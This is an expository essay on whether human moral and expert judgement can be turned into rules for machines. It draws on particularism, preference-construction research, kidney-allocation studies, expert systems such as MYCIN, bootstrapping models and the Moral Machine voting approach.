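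The comparison with grammar has other weaknesses. Cushman and colleagues reject the idea of a single hidden mechanism because people could readily state the action principle but not the intention principle. Also, a speaker who learns the rule for ordering adjectives keeps using it and thinks it correct, whereas some of the people who noticed that physical contact had influenced their moral judgements decided that it shouldn't have. A moral grammar would describe how people judge, but they could still want a machine to judge differently.

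A defender of the analogy can explain order effects by saying that the rule stays fixed while attention and memory interfere with its use, just as tired speakers make grammatical mistakes they would correct on reflection. That is reasonable, but it weakens the theory unless the defender can say in advance which judgements are mistakes. In the philosophers' study, encouraging people to reflect did not reduce the order effect.

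### The case against any finite rule

Some philosophers doubt that a complete rule exists, even a tacit one. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this view to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judging a particular case depends on perception. The view's best-known modern defender is Jonathan Dancy. Nate Jackson, in *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases*, defines Dancy's particularism as the view that there are few or no true moral principles and that people can judge well without them.

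Dancy's main argument is that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. Seven years on the waiting list normally counts in a kidney patient's favour. It may count for nothing if the patient spent five of those years turning down suitable kidneys, but count again if she turned them down so that sicker patients could have them. Each exception can have its own exceptions, and if these never end, no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every new case.

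But a fact's significance can vary with context without the list of conditions being endless. A rule can include conditions, such as "waiting counts unless the patient refused suitable kidneys", and a statistical model can let the weight of one attribute depend on another. So the observation that context matters does not by itself show that morality cannot be codified. Dancy must also claim that no finite set of conditions would be enough.

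John McDowell gave a different argument in 1981. He held that a person may need to understand a moral concept to see why the cases it covers belong together. For example, a blow, a joke, a silence or a gift can be cruel. An outsider who could describe every movement and its effects, but did not understand the moral concern behind the word "cruel", might see nothing that these acts have in common. Even after learning a long list of cruel acts, the outsider might be unable to tell whether the next one belonged on it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis, because the acts form no recognisable shape in non-moral terms.

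Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that moral verdicts clearly respond to non-moral facts. We think it wrong that someone broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to cases they have never met. This ability, and the extent to which people agree about new cases, would be a mystery if right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. The three therefore argue that right acts must share a pattern.

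Tsu's (2013) *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* presents the case against shapelessness as resting on the plausible idea that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu finds the argument uncompelling and thinks shapelessness could still be true. McDowell can agree that learners pick up on a similarity, but say that they can see it only once they share the moral concern.

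The reply still seems to show that there is some pattern in the judgements of anyone who handles new cases reliably. A human brain is finite, and whatever it does to judge a case is in principle a procedure. But the pattern may be too complex for anyone to write down. Nobody could draft or check a rule with a million conditions, even though it is finite. The argument also depends on how well people agree about new cases, and the order effects suggest that even one person may judge the same hard case inconsistently.

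The three-principles study has some bearing on this dispute, although it was designed for another purpose. If moral reasons often reversed direction, contact or intention should sometimes have made an act more acceptable, but in 18 pairs this never happened to the average rating. The size of the effects varied greatly between stories, however, from 0.10 to 1.07 points for contact and from 0.26 to 1.69 for action. A single fixed weight for "the agent touched the victim" would therefore describe people's judgements poorly, even in cases written to be alike. The absence of reversals is also weak evidence about moral life in general, because the researchers chose stories about life and death in which they expected the principles to hold.

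### Recovering a rule or copying verdicts

If moral judgement follows a tacit rule, a builder can recover it without asking anyone to state it. Using the method of Cushman and colleagues, the builder writes pairs of cases that differ in one respect, collects verdicts, and sees which differences change the verdicts. The builder can then combine the results into a rule and test it on new cases. The rule could also be applied to situations that none of the original cases described. People should see the rule before a machine uses it, since they may reject parts of it, as they rejected the contact principle.

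If moral judgement cannot be codified, there is no complete rule to recover, and a builder can at most imitate competent people case by case. A model trained on their choices might predict their verdicts very well on cases like those in its training data. But that success would not justify trusting it with unfamiliar kinds of case, where a fact that had always counted in a patient's favour might count against her. Someone with good judgement would have to recognise and decide those cases.

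A builder cannot tell from accuracy on familiar cases whether people's judgements follow a tacit rule, because a model that had recovered the rule and one that only imitated the verdicts would both score well. A better test is to hold back a whole kind of case instead of a random sample. For kidneys, the builder might fit a model to verdicts about patients who had accepted every suitable offer, then test it on patients who had refused some. If the model failed, the builder could add a condition for refusals and test another kind of case, such as patients who had already received one transplant. If there is a tacit rule, new conditions should eventually become rare. If the builder keeps needing them, either the rule is too long to be practical or there is no rule, and in both cases a person would have to remain available to judge unfamiliar cases.

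## Trade-offs that change with how the question is asked

Tests of whether people know their weights assume that the weights exist before anyone asks about them, which may be false for an unfamiliar trade-off. Few people have ever considered how many years on a waiting list make up for a year of life, so someone who faces the question may have to work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists call such an answer a constructed preference. It depends on how the question is asked because the person forms it while answering.

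Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences as they choose rather than reading them off a master list. He quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire best fits the research on preferences.

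If he is right, a mismatch between stated and fitted weights need not be a failure of self-knowledge, because there may have been no weights to know. A good match, in turn, doesn't show that people had the same weights a month earlier or would have them a month later. The people who made 100 choices between homes could have settled on their weights during the first few choices and reported them accurately at the end.

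### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from asking people for the same preference in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average gains. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

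Participants saw bets in pairs and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should also price it higher, but people often chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the other one.

| Participants | Payoffs | Price requested | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
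|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 83% of safe-bet choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Real money | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether these figures could have come from people who had settled preferences but sometimes answered by mistake. No combination of preferences and error rates fitted the figures. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they reported the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

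People seem to have used different rules for pricing bets and for choosing between them. In the second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more likely people were to price the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55). The relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant, asked to explain his inconsistency, said he had used "two different models".

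The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 people who had played for real money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only when the interviewer showed them how he could exploit them. He would sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. The other two insisted that their original answers were what they really felt.

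Slovic recounts that the economists Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these results, with a design that addressed 13 possible objections, and still found the reversals. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently when they are penalized for inconsistency. A survey about kidney patients has no such penalties, and consistency learned this way would not show which preference, if either, the person held at the start.

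### Rates that people will not state

Choosing and pricing also give different answers when lives are at stake. Slovic describes a problem about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When researchers asked people to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. In the full version, the programme that saved more lives cost $55 million, so anyone who filled in a lower cost for it implied that it was not worth the price. Only 4% gave answers that favoured it.

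Slovic and his colleagues explain the gap by how much work each task requires. A person choosing between two options can take the one that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify and doesn't require a trade-off rate, whereas filling in the missing figure does. If the same happens with kidneys, people would give years of life more weight when choosing between patients than when saying how many extra years of waiting would make two patients equal. A builder who fitted a rule to people's choices would then build a different machine from one who asked the same people for their trade-off rate.

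Some people refuse to give a rate at all. In 2000 Philip Tetlock and his colleagues described taboo trade-offs, which set something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money or another ordinary good. In one of their stories, a hospital administrator must choose between paying for a child's transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child.

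People's choices can still imply a rate that they refuse to state. A voter who rejects a plan to save 50 more lives for another $50 million has in effect valued a life at less than $1 million, and may sincerely deny it. This could be poor self-knowledge, or the voter may understand the implication and refuse to endorse it. Either way, a builder can't get a usable rate by asking for it, and the person would disown a rate fitted to their choices.

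Tetlock's group distinguished taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against a secular one, from tragic trade-offs, in which both values are sacred, as when two patients need the same organ. People may therefore be more willing to trade years of life against years of waiting than to say how many extra hours of work per week would make up for a year of life.

### Weights that hardly respond to the range

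When people state weights directly, they do not adjust them enough for the range of each attribute. A weight that refers to an attribute's full range should rise when the range widens and fall when it narrows.

In the earlier example, a person states weights of 50/50 when years waited range from 0 to 10, so each year of waiting is worth 0.05. The value of a year of life gained depends on how widely the years gained vary across the cases. In the table, patient A would gain 4 more years of life than patient B, and B has waited 5 years longer.

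| Range of years of life | Value of one year of life | Equivalent in years of waiting | A's advantage | B's advantage | Favoured patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.5/20 = 0.025 | 0.5 | 4 × 0.025 = 0.10 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | B |
| 0 to 5 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 | 2 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | A |

The patients and the stated weights are the same in both rows, but the kidney goes to a different person. Someone who meant 50/50 for the wide range and kept the same trade-off rate should have said 20/80 for the narrow one.

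*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their weights to an attribute's range less than the theory requires. On an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is the full adjustment, the average was 0.34. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. In two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), directly stated importance weights did not change with the range. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called this insensitivity "the most common critical mistake".

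However, people who give the same weights when the range changes may not be mistaken about themselves. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people judge importance with a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their answer when a researcher alters the options. Someone who says that years of life matter as much as waiting may be thinking of transplant patients in general. That would be a sensible answer to a different question, and a builder could use it after finding out which range the person had in mind. But von Nitzsch and Weber also tested weights based on people's intuitive ranges and found them no better than weights for the ranges the researchers had set.

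A related fault appears when a researcher splits an attribute into parts. In 1988 Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that the parts together received more weight than the undivided attribute had. Suppose a survey has two attributes, one of them "years waited", and replaces that one with "years on the list" and "years on dialysis". Someone who spreads 100 points evenly would have given waiting 50 points before the split and would give it about 67 afterwards, although nothing about the patients has changed. Most people would adjust a little, so this case is extreme, but whoever writes the list of attributes still has some control over the weights.

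### Swing weighting

Decision analysts try to correct for range insensitivity with swing weighting, which builds the range into the question. The person imagines a patient at the bottom of the range on every attribute and says which attribute they would most like to raise to the top. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then scores the other swings relative to it, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get its weight.

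For the narrow range in the example, the question would be whether going from 0 to 5 years of life gained matters more than going from 0 to 10 years waited. Suppose the person values a year of life as much as half a year of waiting. Five years of life are worth 2.5 years of waiting, so the swing in waiting gets 100 points and the swing in life gets 25. The weights are 80 for waiting and 20 for life, which keeps the original trade-off rate. With the wide range, both swings would get 100 points and the weights would be 50/50.

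Swing weighting makes clear what a weight refers to, but it only helps if people pay attention to the ranges. Fischer tested it alongside direct weights and trade-off questions, and the scores in his experiments ran from 0.12 to 0.78 on the same index. Since the direct weights did not change with the range, the higher scores presumably came from the other two methods, and even the best fell short of full adjustment. Swing weighting also can't give people a trade-off rate they don't have. Someone who has never compared a year of life with a year of waiting still has to construct the comparison.

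### Preferences that fade

People may also adjust their view of the options to suit a choice while they are making it. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, had 57 people rate snacks for pleasure and nutrition, choose between pairs of them, and rate them all again. The second ratings favoured the chosen snack more on both attributes, especially when the choice was hard. Noise in the first ratings can produce some of this shift without any change of opinion, but several studies that controlled for noise still found an effect.

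These shifts may not last. In experiments by Simon (2008) and his colleagues, people's preferences changed while they were deciding, but the changes had disappeared a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. A person who has just allocated a kidney to the patient with more life to gain might therefore briefly overstate how much years of life matter to them in general. A survey that asks for weights right after the choices would record this temporary view, and the weights would match the choices well.

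### The same kidney patients, again and again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tested how steady moral choices are by repeating the same questions. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

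The researchers counted how often each person departed from their usual answer to a pair, meaning the one they gave more often. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The paper's summary gives a rate of changed answers of around 10–18% for controversial pairs, but the reported averages for the four most divisive pairs are between 10% and 14%. In the second study, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time.

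People were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people in the second study typically took 8 seconds over an answer that went against their usual one and 6 seconds over one that agreed with it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, as the controversial pairs did.

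Someone whose weights never changed could show this pattern. In the earlier 75/25 example, the fitted rule gave patient A a 60% chance of being chosen, so a person who followed that rule for years would still choose patient B on 40% of repeats.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of simulated choosers, who applied one fixed rule without error, agreed on 89% across sessions. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed their rules between sessions, but mistakes would also lower agreement, even if a person's weights stayed the same.

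People agreed with themselves only 7 percentage points more than they agreed with strangers, but this gap probably understates how distinctive their views are. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions, which are noisier.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight attributes per patient. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session included the six repeated pairs twice. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common for pairs that people found difficult and among people who used more attributes. Models fitted to different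 sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then split people at the median in two ways, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their fitted models were.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Began with relatively simple rules and came to rely more on their main attribute |
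| Steady | Changing | 49 | Began with more complex rules, then simplified them in the same way |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | Kept using many attributes, with little change in the weights |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Kept using many attributes, with weights that moved between sessions |

The fitted weights for the 153 people in the last row could have moved because these people kept changing their minds or because their answers were noisy. The researchers' measure of movement adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only grow, and noise adds to it.

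The researchers got better evidence by fitting a model to one of a person's sessions and using it to predict that person's later choices. For these 153 people, the model's errors became more frequent with each further set of questions, at least when it was fitted to the first, third or fourth session. Constant noise would make the error rate high but level, so some of these people's rules probably did drift, unless their answers became more careless.

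### What the participants said about their rules

Keswani and colleagues also asked the people who completed all five sessions to describe how they had decided. Participants scored each attribute's influence from −3 to 3, ranked all eight attributes, and could explain their strategy in words. The researchers compared each report with the importance of the attributes in that person's fitted model.

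| Form of self-report | Did its distance from the fitted model differ between the four groups? |
|---|---|
| Scores for influence | Yes, but only just (*H* = 7.69, *p* = 0.05) |
| Ranking | No clear difference (*H* = 1.63, *p* = 0.65) |
| Attributes named in the description | No clear difference (*H* = 4.11, *p* = 0.25) |

*H* measures how far the groups differ, and *p* is the probability of differences at least that large if the groups were really alike. These tests only compare the groups with one another, so they don't show how accurate anyone was. All four groups could rank their attributes equally well or equally badly, and the tests would find no difference.

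Surprisingly, the people with the steadiest answers gave scores that were furthest from their fitted models. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people used few attributes but reported that more had been relevant. That would be a real error of self-knowledge, but the scale may have caused some of the mismatch. If one attribute has nine times the weight of another, the most accurate scores a person can give while still reporting that both mattered are 3 and 1, which the researchers would convert to 75/25 instead of 90/10. People who weight attributes more evenly don't have this problem.

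### Noise, simplification and a change of mind

A changed answer can have at least three causes. Suppose someone gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Friday. This person's rule may rank the two patients so closely that the answer varies from one occasion to the next, which is noise. The person may have stopped considering dependents and body weight and now look only at waiting time, which is simplification. Or they may have decided during the week that long waits are more unjust than they had thought, which is a real change of mind.

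A survey that includes each question only once can't detect any of these. Repeating some pairs within a session, as both kidney studies did, makes it possible to measure noise. A long survey can also detect simplification by comparing early answers with late ones, but it can't show the reason. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who narrow their rule may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. A builder would want to discard the later answers if people were tired, but keep them if people had worked out what matters to them.

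To detect a real change of mind, researchers need at least one more session, held long enough after the first for temporary shifts to fade. Simon's results suggest waiting about a week. The kidney studies covered only a week or two, so they could have missed slower changes. Their participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

Even a lasting change in the fitted weights does not show why the person changed, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to ask people for their reasons as well. People can give false reasons, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, but researchers can check some reasons against later choices. Someone who says, "I hadn't realised how few years people survive on dialysis," should then favour patients who are approaching that limit. If their choices don't change this way, the explanation was probably wrong.

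## Writing down the rules of experts

In the kidney studies, members of the public made a decision that few of them had ever faced. Specialists make the same kind of decision for years, so one might expect them to have steadier rules and to know them better. Computer scientists relied on this assumption in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow subject using specialists' knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. These systems were the first large attempt to specify human judgement for machines by asking people to describe it. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, point out that the usual method assumed that the knowledge already existed and that the builders could find an expert able to put it into words.

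### One of MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. A knowledge engineer interviewed specialists in infectious disease and turned what they said into rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, shows how a user entered one of these rules in 1974. In plain English, the rule is:

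- **If** the organism came from the patient's blood, does not hold a standard violet stain (is "Gram-negative"), is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen, and probably entered through the gut,
- **then** there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is a *Bacteroides*.

The user typed the conditions in near-English and rated the certainty of the conclusion at 9 out of 10. The program then showed its version of the rule for approval, splitting "gram negative rod" into two attributes, stain and shape.

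The certainty figures were hard to set one rule at a time. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 became 0.8. A figure that looked right for one rule could therefore be too high once other rules applied to the same patient. The developers had assumed that experts could write new rules without looking at the old ones or learning how the program combined the figures, but they had to qualify both assumptions. Some experts found it easier to set a figure after comparing the new rule with similar ones. Similarly, the kidney interviewees could rank attributes but not put numbers on them.

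Once a rule was written down, the engineer added it to the program, reran old cases to check for new mistakes, and discussed any with the expert. The expert then tried the program on new cases until it made a mistake, and they repeated the process. They stopped only when a substantial number of new cases caused no problems. The finished rules therefore combined the expert's account of how to decide with repairs made to that account after the expert rejected the program's answers. An expert can recognise a wrong diagnosis without being able to state the rule that would have avoided it.

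Even a correct rule can leave out something the expert knows. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules like MYCIN's are compressed versions of a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding can justify them. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children leaves out the reason, which is that the drug can discolour growing teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe it to a child who would otherwise die, but a program with only the rule would not.

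### Why the rules were hard to get

Builders of expert systems found that getting knowledge out of experts delayed the rest of their work, a problem they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* credits the idea to Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. MYCIN's developers say they had already run into the problem on DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules.

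In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". He thought a second person could uncover this knowledge through painstaking analysis while the expert worked on many specific problems. His example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Using 100 carefully chosen cases, engineers and one lung specialist produced 55 rules that no textbook contained. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' work. Wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree.

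The philosopher Michael Polanyi was less hopeful about what experts could put into words. In 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase that Nisbett and Wilson later reversed for their title. He called such knowledge tacit and gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. Tacit knowledge might still follow a rule that an outsider could find, as with grammar.

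In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that beginners follow rules but experts stop using them. In their view, an expert sees that a situation resembles earlier ones and responds accordingly. When an interviewer insists on rules, the expert goes back to the ones they learned as a beginner, so a program built from those rules will perform no better than a beginner or a merely competent practitioner.

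PUFF counts against the strongest version of this view, because 55 rules reproduced most of one specialist's diagnoses. But this was an easy test, since an instrument had already measured each patient's breathing and the specialist did not have to explain how to notice anything. A doctor who can tell from across the room that a patient is very ill would have much more trouble explaining how.

Many engineers had a more practical explanation for what experts left out, which was that the interviews were poor. An expert asked "How do you diagnose emphysema?" is likely to give a textbook answer, but one asked about a particular patient can recall the case. Ericsson and Simon's account of verbal reports supports this, except for steps that practice has made automatic. If the engineers were right, better interviews should recover much of what is missing.

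### How much experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview methods in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about each action and decision. People who use these methods often say that experts leave out up to 70% of what they know when they describe their work. Much of the support for that figure comes from small studies of surgeons. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2007) examined whether such interviews could add steps and decision points to ordinary surgical teaching.

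In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked surgeons to describe an emergency operation in which a temporary tube carries blood past a damaged artery. Those who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview produced a much fuller description, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the improvement may be partly due to that surgeon rather than the method.

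A study at the University of Southern California videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, which opens an airway through the front of the neck, and then gave each of them a structured interview. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons, drew up a "gold standard" list of steps, and checked the experts' accounts against it. While teaching, the experts left out about half of the actions and more than 70% of the decisions. The structured interviews raised the share of all steps they mentioned from a little under half to about two thirds.

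These percentages depend on the list. It contained only about five decisions, so missing one more would add about 20 percentage points to an expert's omissions. The list also came from interviews, so a step that no surgeon mentioned could not count as missing, and the true loss may be greater. But a surgeon may skip a step while teaching because the trainee can see it, or because that surgeon does not use it. The 70% therefore applies to the decisions listed for a particular operation and does not measure how much of all expert knowledge is tacit.

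The results give some support to both the engineers and Polanyi. Better questions recovered many of the missing steps, so the experts could still access some of what they had left out, but about a third of the list was still missing. Experts often omit decisions, which is a particular problem for a builder because decisions supply the "if" in an if-then rule.

### When a model of the expert beats the expert

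Instead of interviewing an expert, a builder can fit a model to the expert's judgements. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that such a model could be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic from the patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with those diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31.

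Bootstrapping means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The gain in Goldberg's study was small, and it may have had little to do with the psychologists' particular weights. Dawes and Corrigan's random weights averaged 0.30 on the same problem.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared judges with models of those judges across many tasks, including medical diagnosis and financial forecasting. The figures below come from the 2007 version of their analysis, which covers 259 tasks; the version they published in 2008 covers 249.

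| Judges | Average correlation between judgements and outcomes | Average correlation between models and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| People with some training | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The experts faced different and often less predictable tasks than the novices, so their low figure does not mean that they were worse. But the models' advantage over experts almost disappears. These figures are also estimates of how well the models would do if people used them. Karelaia and Hogarth note that only predictions for new cases can really test a model.

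The models' advantage comes from consistency, which a formula called the lens model equation makes precise:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

*R*ₑ is how well the best linear model of the attributes predicts the outcome, and *R*ₛ is how well a linear model predicts the person's judgements. *G* is the correlation between the two models' predictions, so it is high if the person's weights suit the task. *C* is the correlation between the two models' errors. If *C* is zero, the person's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. The model of the person applies the same weights every time, which makes *R*ₛ equal to 1, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ. With the averages from the meta-analysis, the person's accuracy would be about 0.51 (0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80) and the model's about 0.64 (0.81 × 0.79).

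Suppose a doctor forecasts how long transplanted kidneys will last. She sees two patients with the same records on different days, and forecasts 9 years for one and 12 for the other because she is tired or has just seen an unusually healthy patient. This variation has nothing to do with the kidneys, so it makes her forecasts worse. A model fitted to hundreds of her forecasts averages out the variation and gives both patients the same number.

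The model also leaves out any knowledge of the doctor's that a weighted sum of the recorded attributes cannot express. That knowledge contributes to *C*, which averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts may use facts the researchers did not record, or combine the recorded ones in a more complicated way. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that models had a smaller advantage when people had to find or assess the facts (0.05) than when researchers supplied them (0.10). Someone still has to notice that a patient looks ill and record it as an attribute before a model of the doctor can use it.

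Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback, because judges outside the laboratory rarely get it. Across 52 tasks, the models' average advantage in accuracy over the judges was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. In a smaller set of tasks, the average advantage was 0.23 after corrections for measurement error and similar faults. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* recommends such corrections, but a hospital using the model would have to rely on the hospital's own imperfect measurements. The evidence that models are more accurate than novices is fairly good. The evidence on experts suggests that a model is often about as accurate as they are and sometimes more accurate. It could still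 be worth using because it costs little and isn't affected by fatigue.

### Judgements with no outcome to check

All these comparisons need an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a company's bankruptcy, against which to score both the person and the model. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without one. In kidney allocation, only some judgements have such an outcome. If a doctor forecasts that patient A will gain 20 years from a transplant, researchers can later check how long A lived with it. But they can't check whether A's extra years mattered more than patient B's longer wait.

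Without an outcome, a researcher can still calculate *R*ₛ, which requires only the attributes and the person's judgements. The other terms in the equation all refer to the outcome. The researcher can therefore measure how consistently someone follows a linear rule, but not whether following it more consistently would improve their moral judgements.

Suppose a model fitted to a doctor's past choices favours patient A, but the doctor gives the kidney to patient B. She may have misread the record, or she may have noticed that B had turned down earlier kidneys so that sicker patients could have them, which the model did not take into account. Researchers can check whether a judge's departures from a model make her forecasts more accurate, but they have no such check for allocation decisions. A builder who treats every departure as noise will remove the doctor's good exceptions along with her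 mistakes. Giving her the same case again would expose most slips, but it would not distinguish a deliberate exception from a settled prejudice, because she would repeat both.

Researchers can score decisions against other experts' opinions instead of an outcome. In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN that Feigenbaum describes, a panel of experts reviewed the program's decisions. In 90% of the cases, most of the panel said the decisions were the same as their own would have been, or as good. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks in which researchers had scored judgements against a subjective standard, such as another doctor's opinion. The models' advantage in those tasks was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, which is too wide to show whether they helped. Even a precise result would measure only agreement with the people who set the standard. If a whole panel gave too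 little weight to time on the waiting list, a model that made the same mistake would get a high score.

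## Learning moral rules from people's choices

When a moral judgement has no outcome to check it against, a builder can still find out what people would choose. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using those choices as the standard. They argued that engineers could automate ethical decisions this way without settling which moral theory is true. Engineers would fit a rule to each person's choices, then make decisions by a vote among the rules. Later researchers call this virtual democracy.

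### The Moral Machine

The choices came from the Moral Machine, a website that presents dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors see 13 dilemmas in a session and decide who should die in each. In one, the car can kill either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including an executive and a girl. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the site, reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

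Awad and colleagues studied the choices to learn how people judge. Noothigattu's team used 18.3 million of them, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make such decisions itself. They described each possible outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 characters, and how many there were in total. They then fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, modelling the randomness in those choices with a curve almost identical to the logistic one, and averaged everyone's weights. The car would use the average weights to score its options and choose the best only if it could not avoid harm and the law did not settle the matter.

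The car picks the highest-scoring option without holding a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all the common voting rules would accept that option once a single model of this kind represents everyone. To check how much distortion the averaging had caused, they compared the average model with a vote among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas with two options. The two methods chose the same option 98.2% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often either agreed with people.

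The individual models were probably rough. In a simulation with only ten attributes, the fitted models gave the right group decision 84% of the time after 30 choices per person, and 92% after 100. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about 14 choices each, too few to determine 23 weights. The researchers expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people. That is reasonable for random errors, but a bias that most visitors share, such as preferring the option on the left, would not cancel out.

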